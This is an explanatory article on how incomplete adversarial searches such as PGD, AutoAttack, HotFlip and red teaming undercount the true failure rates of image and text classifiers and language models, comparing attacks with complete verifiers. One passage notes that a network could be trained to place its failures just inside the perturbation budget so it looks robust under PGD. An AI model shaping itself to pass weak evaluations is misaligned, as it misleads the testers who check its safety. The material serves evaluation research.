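# How much incomplete adversarial search underestimates an AI system's true failure rate

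## What it means for a search to miss failures

People mostly test AI systems for safety by looking for failures. For an image classifier, a failure is a wrong label. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, it may be a leaked phone number or working instructions for a poison. Testers may run an optimisation algorithm that alters an input step by step until the output goes wrong, draw inputs at random, feed a program streams of malformed data (fuzzing), or pay people to attack the system by hand (red teaming). These searches are incomplete because they can find failures but cannot show that none remain. A result such as "the attack succeeded on 8% of inputs" therefore depends on the attack as well as the system, and the true failure rate may be higher.

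Researchers sometimes know a system's true failure rate, because they computed it or planted the failures themselves, and can then count the failures a search missed.

A classifier labels 1,000 photographs of animals. A tester may change every pixel of a photograph by up to a fixed small amount, called the perturbation budget. The classifier mislabels 50 of the unchanged photographs, and these are plain errors. It labels another 100 correctly when they are unchanged, but they are vulnerable, meaning that for each one some change within the budget produces a wrong label. It labels the remaining 850 correctly under every change within the budget. The tester can count the plain errors but does not know how many of the other 950 photographs are vulnerable. An attack finds a change that produces a wrong label for 80 of the 100 vulnerable photographs but not for the other 20.

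### Three questions with different answers

One question is whether any failure exists in a stated set of inputs. The answer is yes or no, not a rate, and one failure settles it. Much red teaming aims only to answer this question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls such work a type of "existence proof", which produces examples and should not be read as a measurement. For the photographs the answer is yes, and the plain errors showed this before any attack began.

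Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use "adversarial error" for the share of inputs that fail for at least one change within the perturbation budget. This includes inputs the system gets wrong unaltered, since leaving the input alone is one of the permitted changes. In effect, the tester checks whether any permitted change causes a failure for each of the 1,000 photographs. The answer is yes for 150 of them, so the adversarial error is 15%. The figure is meaningless without the budget, and a larger budget can raise it but not lower it.

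How often does the system fail in use? That depends on which inputs arrive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the probability of misclassification per input as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density for x to be the next input. If users send ordinary photographs like those in the test, λ is about 5%. The vulnerable photographs add nothing, because nobody sends the altered versions. If one photograph in a hundred comes from an attacker who always finds a working change where there is one, λ is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 15% = 5.1%. Only when every photograph comes from such an attacker does λ reach the adversarial error of 15%.

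Language models complicate this because the same query can produce a different answer each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use it to build three measures: worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries, behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above some threshold, and aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n queries is answered once. Aggregate risk equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so it can be large even when every p is tiny. If p is 1 in 100,000 for every query, the aggregate risk is about 9.5% for ten thousand queries and nearly 100% for a million.

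A model can have failures close to typical inputs even though a user who supplies random inputs will practically never meet one. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a toy problem, in which a network was trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran an attack that moves along the sphere from a random starting point, so that every altered point is still a legitimate input, and it found errors. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, but Gilmer and colleagues note that this does not imply there were none.

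### Attacks, verifiers and complete methods

An optimising attack on a classifier tries to lower a number, typically the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. The classifier has failed when this number drops below zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, computes which way to change each pixel to lower the number, takes a small step, pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget if the step left it, and repeats. PGD is not guaranteed to find the lowest value. Some defences also flatten or scramble the gradients it follows, so the attack stalls even though the network still has many failures.

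In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured using that attack. They note that average error on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average error, whereas an attack gives an estimate of adversarial risk that is biased downwards. Testing on more images reduces the sampling noise but not this bias.

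Incomplete verifiers err in the opposite direction from adversarial search. They compute a region that contains every output a permitted change could produce, rather than trying changes one at a time. Finding the exact region takes a lot of computation, so they use a simpler, larger one. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the larger region, the input is certified, and no permitted change can break it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the points where the correct label doesn't score highest may be ones that no real input produces. Maleki and Adibi (2026) state in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that such a verifier can leave a robust input unproved but never certifies a vulnerable one.

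Given enough time, a complete method returns either a failure or a proof of safety for every input. The simplest complete method tries every permitted change, which is feasible for a few typos in a short sentence. Images have too many possible pixel changes for this, so Tjeng and colleagues turn the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Their networks consist largely of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A 0-or-1 variable records which of these a unit does, unless the unit does the same thing under every permitted change, in which case it needs no variable. The solver then either finds a permitted image that satisfies every constraint and gets a wrong label, which is an adversarial example, or proves that no such image exists, which is called a certificate.

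The survey *SoK* (2020) describes another approach, branch-and-bound, which starts by running an incomplete verifier. Whenever the verifier can't reach a verdict, the method splits the problem into cases according to what one unit does and runs the verifier again on each case.

A complete verifier can take a very long time to finish, because the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues note that one with a time limit behaves like an incomplete verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for such tools in which the largest network had 138 million parameters, which is small compared with a current language model. A proof about exact arithmetic also may not hold on a computer that rounds.

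### Closing in from both sides

Each genuine failure raises the lower bound on the true error, and each certificate reduces the upper bound. In the example, 50 plain errors and 80 successful attacks put the adversarial error at 13% or more. If an incomplete verifier certifies 800 photographs, at most 200 can fail, so the adversarial error is 20% or less. That leaves 70 photographs undecided. If a complete method then finds failures for 20 of them and proves the other 50 safe, the adversarial error is exactly 15%.

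In practice, the range of possible failure rates can be wide. For one network that reads handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi report that at most 48% of inputs were robust, but a computationally intensive verifier certified only 22%, so the failing share was between 52% and 78%. When they first ran a verifier that needed less computation, the two together certified 36%, which lowered the top of the range to 64% for the same network. For another digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues used a complete verification method to find the exact adversarial error, 4.38%. PGD had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and earlier certificates had shown that it was at most 5.82%.

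The same reasoning applies to a language model's reply to a single fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible replies, always extends the most probable unfinished branch, and checks each finished reply against a fixed rule. If the bad replies found so far have a total probability of 3% and the unresolved branches have a total probability of 7%, the failure rate for that prompt is between 3% and 10%.

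The measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate only if the failures counted are real. With an image classifier, anyone can check a failure by rerunning the network on the altered picture. With a language model, a person or another model has to judge whether a reply was harmful, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as the judge's true-positive rate times the true failure rate, plus its false-positive rate times the share of harmless replies. If the true rate is 5% and the judge recognises 90% of harmful replies but also flags 10% of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, which is almost three times the true rate and so not a lower bound.

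### The miss rate

Let T be the number of truly failing cases and F the number that a search found, all of them genuine. The miss rate m is the share that the search did not find, (T − F)/T. Hence F = T(1 − m), and

true = found / (1 − m).

The answer depends on whether the plain errors are in the count.

| | Plain errors left out | Plain errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Truly failing | 100 | 150 |
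| Found | 80 | 130 |
| Missed | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 13.3% |

The figures within each column are consistent, since 80/0.8 is 100 and 130/0.867 is 150. But someone who applies the 20% miss rate to the 130 gets 162.5 failing photographs, more than the actual 150. Counting the plain errors also makes a search look better on a bad classifier, because no search can miss them. If there had been 400 of them, the same attack with the same 20 misses would have had a miss rate of 4%. Leaving them out gives a better measure of the search, and "miss rate" without qualification means the rate that excludes them.

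The multiplier 1/(1 − m) is 1.25 when the miss rate m is 20%, 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%, so when a search misses nearly everything, a small error in m can double or halve the estimate. If the search found nothing, the estimate is zero for any m below 100%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that an observed harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model. A miss rate depends on the same things, so applying one system's miss rate to another is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

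### When random sampling finds nothing

Random sampling misses every failure when all the draws pass. If each independent draw fails with probability p, the chance that n draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 draws is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 draws. A tester who sees no failures can still calculate an upper confidence bound on p, but with 500 draws the bound is loose.

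Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at half that rate, so it hardly helps distinguish the two. At a rate of 1 in 100, by contrast, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. A sample of n prompts can't distinguish between rates far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the sample average is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

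If a system fails with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an "attack success rate" should be reported with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a prompt that draws a harmful reply 1% of the time. With 392 tries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 98%. They found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 replies per prompt to choose from, while the other scored 31% with only one, so the scores can't show which attack is stronger.

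### Three ways to learn a miss rate

Finding m requires knowing T, or at least more about T than the search revealed. The cleanest way is to compute T with a complete method, either by enumerating the inputs if there are few enough or by running a verifier if the network is small enough.

Another way to estimate how many failures a search misses is to plant some and count how many it finds. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks' makers deliberately hid these from attacks to test verifiers, so an attack's miss rate on them would be a poor guide to its miss rate on failures that arise by accident. Any test with planted failures raises the question of how closely they resemble accidental ones, which is not always this easy to answer.

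Where neither is possible, a search can only be compared with a stronger one. Suppose a weaker attack on the photographs had found 60 of the 80 failures that the better attack found, and no others. It would have missed 25% of the better attack's failures but 40% of the 100 that exist. Putting the 25% into the formula gives 60/0.75 = 80, which is the better attack's count. The comparison gives only a minimum for what the weaker attack missed, because it leaves out the failures that both attacks missed.

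Even the minimum estimate of missed failures can be large. Uesato and colleagues retested PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, and drove its accuracy below 10%. The original evaluation had found failures on 25% of the images when at least 90% could fail. It therefore missed at least 72% of the failures, counting images that were misclassified without any attack. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, their attacks left the upper bound on accuracy unchanged at about 47%. Comparing the two searches cannot show whether the original attack on that network found nearly all the failures or both searches missed the same ones.

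## Image classifiers whose exact error has been computed

Researchers can run a complete method on a small image classifier to see which failures an attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues ran both a complete method and PGD on several networks that label handwritten digits or small colour photographs. They used the same images for both, so their results show how many failures PGD missed. Most studies of this kind date from 2017 to 2023, and their networks are tiny compared with current ones.

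### How projected gradient descent searches

PGD works with a loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attack looks for a change δ to the image X that makes the loss as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than the budget ε. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write one step as

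δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L(X + δ, y)))

where y is the correct label. The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. PGD keeps only the signs, so every pixel moves by the same amount α. P then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the budget. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, suppose the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.04. A pixel that is already 0.08 brighter than in the original goes to 0.12 if its gradient is positive, and P returns it to 0.10. The attack succeeds when the network mislabels the altered image.

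PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several random starts. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps per image to cause a misclassification in an undefended network that labels ordinary photographs. Defended networks are harder to attack, and they misclassify some images only after thousands of steps.

More steps don't always help, though. When PGD uses a fixed step size and no memory of earlier steps, each step depends only on the current altered image, so if it returns to an image it has already tried, it repeats the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when this happens, which cut the computation by up to 96% without changing any result. Once PGD loops, it will find nothing more from that starting point, but this doesn't prove that the image is safe.

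### How a solver covers every permitted change

The units that replace negative numbers with zero are called rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each takes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(x, 0). The weighted sums are linear, so a solver can handle them directly, but the maximum is not. Suppose that x always lies between l and u under the permitted changes. Tjeng and colleagues then replace y = max(x, 0) with

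y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. If a = 1, the constraints require y ≥ x and y ≤ x, so y equals x. Since y can't be negative, x can't be either. If a = 0, they require y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so y is 0, and x can't be positive. Together, the two cases reproduce the unit exactly.

If the solver could also choose values of a between 0 and 1, the problem would be much easier to solve but no longer exact. At x = 0 the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed constraints would allow any output up to 1.2, with the maximum at a = 0.4. Some incomplete verifiers solve this relaxed problem.

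The full program also requires each pixel to stay within the budget and some wrong label to score higher than the correct one.

With n such variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, and the small convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues studied most has 4,804 units. But most units don't need a variable, because l is at least 0 or u is at most 0. At a budget of 0.1, only about 121 units needed one for an average image. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then reached an answer without having to try both values of any variable.

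Tight bounds l and u are therefore important. Tjeng and colleagues first use interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst case for each input to a unit. This is fast, but the bounds are loose because the inputs can't all take their worst values at once. They solve a linear program to get a tighter bound only where interval arithmetic leaves a unit unsettled. They compute these bounds over the permitted changes to one image. When they computed them over every possible image instead, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

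The difficulty of computing the exact error depends more on the number of unsettled units than on the size of the network. The computation ran out of time on only 0.31% of the photographs for a network with 107,496 units, but on 16% of the digits for a network with 500 units, of which about 298 were unsettled for an average image.

### What PGD missed

All the networks in the table below were trained in some way to be robust. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss that a permitted change can cause. Adversarial training uses PGD to alter the training images and teaches the network to label them correctly. The PGD and adversarial error figures include plain errors, but the miss rate excludes them. In the first row, for example, 4.38% − 1.89% = 2.49% of the images were vulnerable, and PGD missed 0.27% of all images, or 11% of the vulnerable ones.

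| Images | Network and training | Budget | Plain errors | Failing under PGD | Adversarial error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Digits | Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Digits | Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Digits | Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
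| Digits | Two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Digits | Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
| Digits | Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| Digits | Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Digits | One hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
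| Photographs | Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| Photographs | Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The first five rows give exact error rates. At a perturbation budget of 0.4, a tester who relied on PGD would have reported an error rate of 39%, when the true rate was 49%. PGD missed 43% of the images that the model classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify. These missed images were 20% of all failures, including images the model misclassified without an attack.

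These miss rates don't transfer well. PGD showed that 13.09% of the images were vulnerable at a budget of 0.4. Correcting that figure with the 11% miss rate from the first row gives an estimate of 14.7%, far below the true 22.85%.

The small convolutional networks in the first four rows share a design, but each was trained separately for its own budget, so the rise from 11% to 43% doesn't show the effect of a larger budget alone. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a digit network trained for a budget of 0.4 and tested at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Gowal and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, then a solver using Tjeng and colleagues' encoding. PGD missed at most 21%, 30% and 34% of the vulnerable images at the three budgets. These are maximums because Gowal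 and colleagues count an image as failing if the solver runs out of time.

How much an attack misses also depends on the network. At a budget of 0.3, the same PGD attack missed at most 6% of the vulnerable images on a network with a different kind of certified training.

For the digit network with one hidden layer, the solver reached its 20-minute limit so often that the adversarial error is known only to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%. An earlier verifier had certified 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, out of 10,000 tested, which lowers the upper bound to 27.09%. Given this narrower range, PGD missed between 28% and 68% of the vulnerable images. Tjeng and colleagues also made the network easier to check by setting its smallest weights to zero, including 80% of those in the first layer. That left only 3% of the images undecided and put the error between 15.03% and 18.26%,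 but this range applies only to the altered network.

A complete method that runs out of time can find fewer failures than an attack. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with a free one, GLPK, their method found failures for 3.50% of the images on the network in the first row, while PGD had found failures for 4.11%.

### Why PGD missed them

PGD misses more often when the nearest failure lies just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable digits by the distance to their nearest failure and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many of its failures as possible just inside the budget, so that it would look robust under PGD but still be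 vulnerable.

They explain this by the size of each failure's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which PGD reaches that failure. If the basins cover a share q of the permitted region, k independent random starts all miss with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 5%, ten starts all miss 60% of the time. A failure close to the original image usually leaves room for more failures around it, which allows larger basins. A failure at the edge of the budget may have a basin so small that restarts hardly help.

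Gowal and colleagues give the example of an image of an eight. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten starting points and found no change within a budget of 0.1 that made their network mislabel the image. The solver found a change within that budget that made the network label it a two. Gowal and colleagues then plotted the loss across a flat slice of the permitted region, with one axis pointing towards PGD's best attempt and the other towards the change the solver found. The network mislabelled the image only in a corner of the slice, and over much of the slice the gradient pointed towards PGD's attempt instead.

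Gowal and colleagues found that PGD can bounce between the edges of the region without reaching the corner, which they attribute to step sizes that don't shrink enough. Suppose a failure requires one pixel to be 0.08 brighter, the budget is 0.10 and the step is fixed at 0.04. From 0.10 the gradient moves the pixel down to 0.06, and from 0.06 it moves it back up to 0.10, so PGD never reaches 0.08. A smaller step could. Doldo and colleagues often saw loops of this kind at the edge of the region.

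PGD can also get stuck because the gradient vanishes. If a network is so confident in the correct label that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, its sign is also zero and the pixels don't change.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found that random changes to the starting point did little to help a different gradient attack. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest failure. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the failure that a complete verifier had found, the attack reached it. If the attack did badly on an image when aiming for one wrong label, it often did badly on the same image when aiming for others. For one image of a nine, the true nearest failures were between 21% and 47% closer than the ones the attack had found. An average miss rate can therefore hide a few images on which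 the attack nearly always does badly.

### How far away the nearest failure is

Some researchers measure the distance to the nearest failure, which is the smallest budget at which an image fails. An attack can overestimate this distance but not underestimate it, because any failure it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one.

Carlini and colleagues tried to make a network with only 72 hidden units label each of ten digits as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 attempts. For each attempt, they started from the failure the attack had found and used a complete verifier to search for a closer one, narrowing the range until they knew the distance to the nearest failure to within 0.001. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 attempts on an ordinary network and 81 on one with adversarial training. On both networks, the nearest failure was on average 11.6% closer than the attack's,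 so the attack's distance was about 13% too long. When they measured distance by adding up the changes to all the pixels, the attack's distance was about 7% too long on the adversarially trained network.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, found smaller errors. They combined six attacks, including PGD, with random noise, and kept the closest failure that any of them found for each image. They then computed the true distance with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The attacks' distances averaged 4.09% too long across nine digit networks and 2.21% too long across nine networks that label small colour photographs. With faster attack settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation made little difference.

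AutoAttack, a later standard, did much worse in another test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of attacks that need no tuning. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) ran AutoAttack on 40 digits for each of three networks. A complete verifier then searched for closer failures, reducing the distance by 2% at a time until it proved there were none or 30 minutes had passed. It found a closer failure in 53.3% of the 120 cases. In those cases, the distance fell by 26.3% on average and by 58% at most. A 26.3% fall means AutoAttack's distance was about 36% too long.

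Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate their averages. Wu and colleagues' 26.3% averages only the cases that improved. Counting the others as zero gives an average fall of 14% across all 120 cases, still far more than you would expect from Marro and Lombardi's figures.

The networks also differed in depth, with at most two hidden layers in Marro and Lombardi's and two, four or six in Wu and colleagues'. Marro and Lombardi set up their attacks to find the closest failure. Croce and Hein define an attack's task as finding a failure within a fixed budget, which doesn't reward finding a closer one.

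The studies also left out different cases. Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which the verifier couldn't prove that it had found the nearest failure. These were on average 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs, but 44% for one photograph network. If those images are also harder for attacks, the reported errors are too small. Wu and colleagues kept the cases in which their verifier ran out of time, so some of AutoAttack's distances may be even further off than they found. They also searched only for failures with the same wrong label as AutoAttack's, and a failure with a different label might have been closer. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

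### How an error in distance becomes a missed image

Suppose an attack always finds a failure at 1 + e times the true distance to the nearest one. With a budget of ε, it misses every image whose nearest failure is between ε/(1 + e) and ε away. For an error e of 4% and a budget of 0.1, that range is 0.096 to 0.1. If the distances of the vulnerable images were spread evenly from zero to the budget, the attack would miss about 4% of those images. With an error of 36%, it would miss about 26%.

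But the distances to the nearest failure may not be spread evenly, especially after training for robustness. Gowal and colleagues' results for their network at different budgets give a rough idea of the spread. Their solver showed that at most 6.39% of images were vulnerable at a budget of 0.3, and at most 13.22% at 0.4. If these upper bounds are the true shares, 52% of the images vulnerable at 0.4 had their nearest failure between 0.3 and 0.4, the last quarter of the budget. The same calculation with PGD's counts gives 49%.

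If the distances are spread evenly within that last quarter, an attack whose distances are 4% too long would miss about 8% of the vulnerable images at a budget of 0.4, twice as many as under an even spread. An attack would miss 34% of them, the most that PGD can have missed, only if its distances were about 20% too long. An average distance error of a few percent is therefore consistent with a low miss rate but doesn't guarantee one. The miss rate depends on how large the error is for images near the budget and how many of those there are.

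### Correcting the distances

Marro and Lombardi note that an attack whose distances were always 10% too long would be almost as useful as an exact method, because a tester could simply shorten them. They therefore fitted a straight line for each network:

estimated true distance = α₁d + α₀

where d is the attack's distance. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average. If α₁ were 0.96 and α₀ were 0, for example, an attack distance of 0.103 would become 0.099. An image that the attack had failed to break within a budget of 0.1 would then count as vulnerable.

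A line fitted through the middle of the data would still overestimate many of the true distances. Marro and Lombardi therefore also fitted lines by quantile regression, which lets the tester choose what share of the true distances should fall below the line. With a share of 1%, nearly every estimate is shorter than the true distance, so the tester misses few vulnerable images but wrongly flags more safe ones, and a share of 99% has the opposite effect.

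They tested this by repeatedly fitting the line to four fifths of a network's images and checking it on the rest. On average, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the true distances fell below the 1% line, except for one network with the faster attack settings, where 4.1% did. The 99% line was less reliable. On one digit network, only 90% of the true distances fell below it.

The correction needs exact distances for many images on the same network, so it can't replace the complete method. A tester could save work by computing exact distances for some images and applying the line to the others. Using it on a different network would be riskier. The average error ranged from 0.26% on one photograph network to 8.76% on one digit network, and Marro and Lombardi say their results may not hold for other data or defences.

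Images on which the verifier fails can't be used to fit the line, so the correction will be too small if the attacks do worst on those images. The corrected count is also no longer a lower bound, because it can include images that the line flags but for which no failure has been found.

### Stronger attacks and larger networks

Other attacks have found failures that PGD missed. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) tested an attack based on semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that can give good approximate answers to problems with many local optima. On handwritten digits, it found failures for 30% of the images on which PGD had found none. This figure differs from PGD's miss rate because it excludes the images on which PGD succeeded and may include some that had no failure to find.

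In another test, PGD succeeded on 138 images. Awasthi and colleagues ranked the remaining images by how easy they should be to break, and their attack broke 45 of the first 100. PGD therefore missed at least 45 failures, about a quarter of the 183 that the two attacks found.

AutoAttack seems to have found fewer additional failures on large networks. One of its attacks, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs and carries some of its earlier movement into each new step to avoid loops. Doldo and colleagues found that it often did no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes did worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, fixed-step PGD typically came within 1% of the accuracy reported by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers that uses AutoAttack. PGD may have found nearly all the failures on these networks, but no exact error is available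 to check this.

Gowal and colleagues came closest to checking this on ImageNet, using photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation budget of 1/255. Their certified network mislabelled 84.04% of the photographs with no attack and 90.88% under PGD, and they proved that no attack within the budget could raise the error above 93.87%. PGD could therefore have missed up to 30% of the photographs that the network labelled correctly but that were vulnerable to attack. An adversarially trained network had much lower error rates, 51.52% with no attack and 70.03% under PGD, but Gowal and colleagues had no useful upper bound for it.

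Attacks and proofs still give widely different results even on some digit classifiers, such as the one in Maleki and Adibi's 2026 comparison. Wu and colleagues found that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest failure, but they didn't report what share of vulnerable images it misses at a fixed budget.

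## Text classifiers checked against every allowed typo and synonym

For short texts, a complete method can try every permitted change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this to find out what the HotFlip attack misses. They trained small networks, each with one convolutional layer, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to sort news articles into four topics. They allowed up to three typos or three synonyms in a review, and up to two typos in a news article. A typo replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard, and the synonyms came from a database of paraphrases.

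### How HotFlip chooses a typo

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed the attack for networks that read text one character at a time. Such a network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position in the list shows which character it is. The gradient of the loss has a number for every entry in the list, including the entries for characters that aren't in the text. HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing character a with character b as

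change in loss ≈ (gradient for b) − (gradient for a)

If, for example, the gradient is 0.2 for the "d" in "mood" and 1.1 for a "P" in the same place, the estimated rise in loss from swapping them is 0.9. HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to score every possible replacement in the text. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a news item about Soweto from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence.

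To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each, and adds another change. This saves a lot of computation, but a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input, and replacing a letter is a large one. The gradient-based estimate can therefore give a harmful typo a low score, causing the search to drop it.

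### Running every variant

One review sentence, "you've seen them a million times", has 26 letters with one permitted typo each. That allows 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in total. The network correctly labelled the original sentence negative, and HotFlip found no variant that changed the label. Huang and colleagues ran every variant and found that changing "seen" to "sern" made the network label it positive. Trying only the 26 single typos would have found this failure.

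HotFlip also missed label changes caused by replacing one word with a synonym. In one such case, a sentence praised a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", and replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

The number of variants grows quickly with the budget. The review sentence with the most variants had 206 for one typo, 21,116 for two and 1,436,026 for three. Synonym swaps produced at most 5,136 variants, with a budget of three. A news article could have 260,282 variants with two typos, and Huang and colleagues could not enumerate the variants with three.

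They trained each network in four ways. The first, ordinary training, used only the original texts. The second added texts with random changes, and the third added altered texts that HotFlip produced during training. The fourth, verifiable training, was certified training with an incomplete verifier adapted to text. The verifier takes the network's numerical representation of every text with one change and moves each of these points three times as far from the original. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over the whole region between the moved points, which contains every text with up to three changes.

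The miss rate follows from three accuracies:

miss rate = (accuracy under HotFlip − accuracy under enumeration) / (accuracy with no changes − accuracy under enumeration)

| Task | Training | No changes | Under HotFlip | Under enumeration | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, three typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 38% |
| Reviews, three typos | Random changes | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 36% |
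| Reviews, three typos | Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 92% |
| Reviews, three typos | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Reviews, three synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 10% |
| Reviews, three synonyms | Random changes | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 8% |
| Reviews, three synonyms | Against HotFlip | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 21% |
| Reviews, three synonyms | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 13% |
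| News, two typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 42% |
| News, two typos | Random changes | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% | 34% |
| News, two typos | Against HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 44% |
| News, two typos | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0% |

A tester who relied on HotFlip would have reported that the third network in the table kept 74.9% accuracy against typos, when its true accuracy was 25.8%.

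The zeros for verifiable training are based on only about 20 reviews, the 1.1% of the 1,821 test reviews that were vulnerable to typos after this training. HotFlip found a successful attack on each of them. With synonyms, more reviews were vulnerable and HotFlip missed some.

### What training against HotFlip removes

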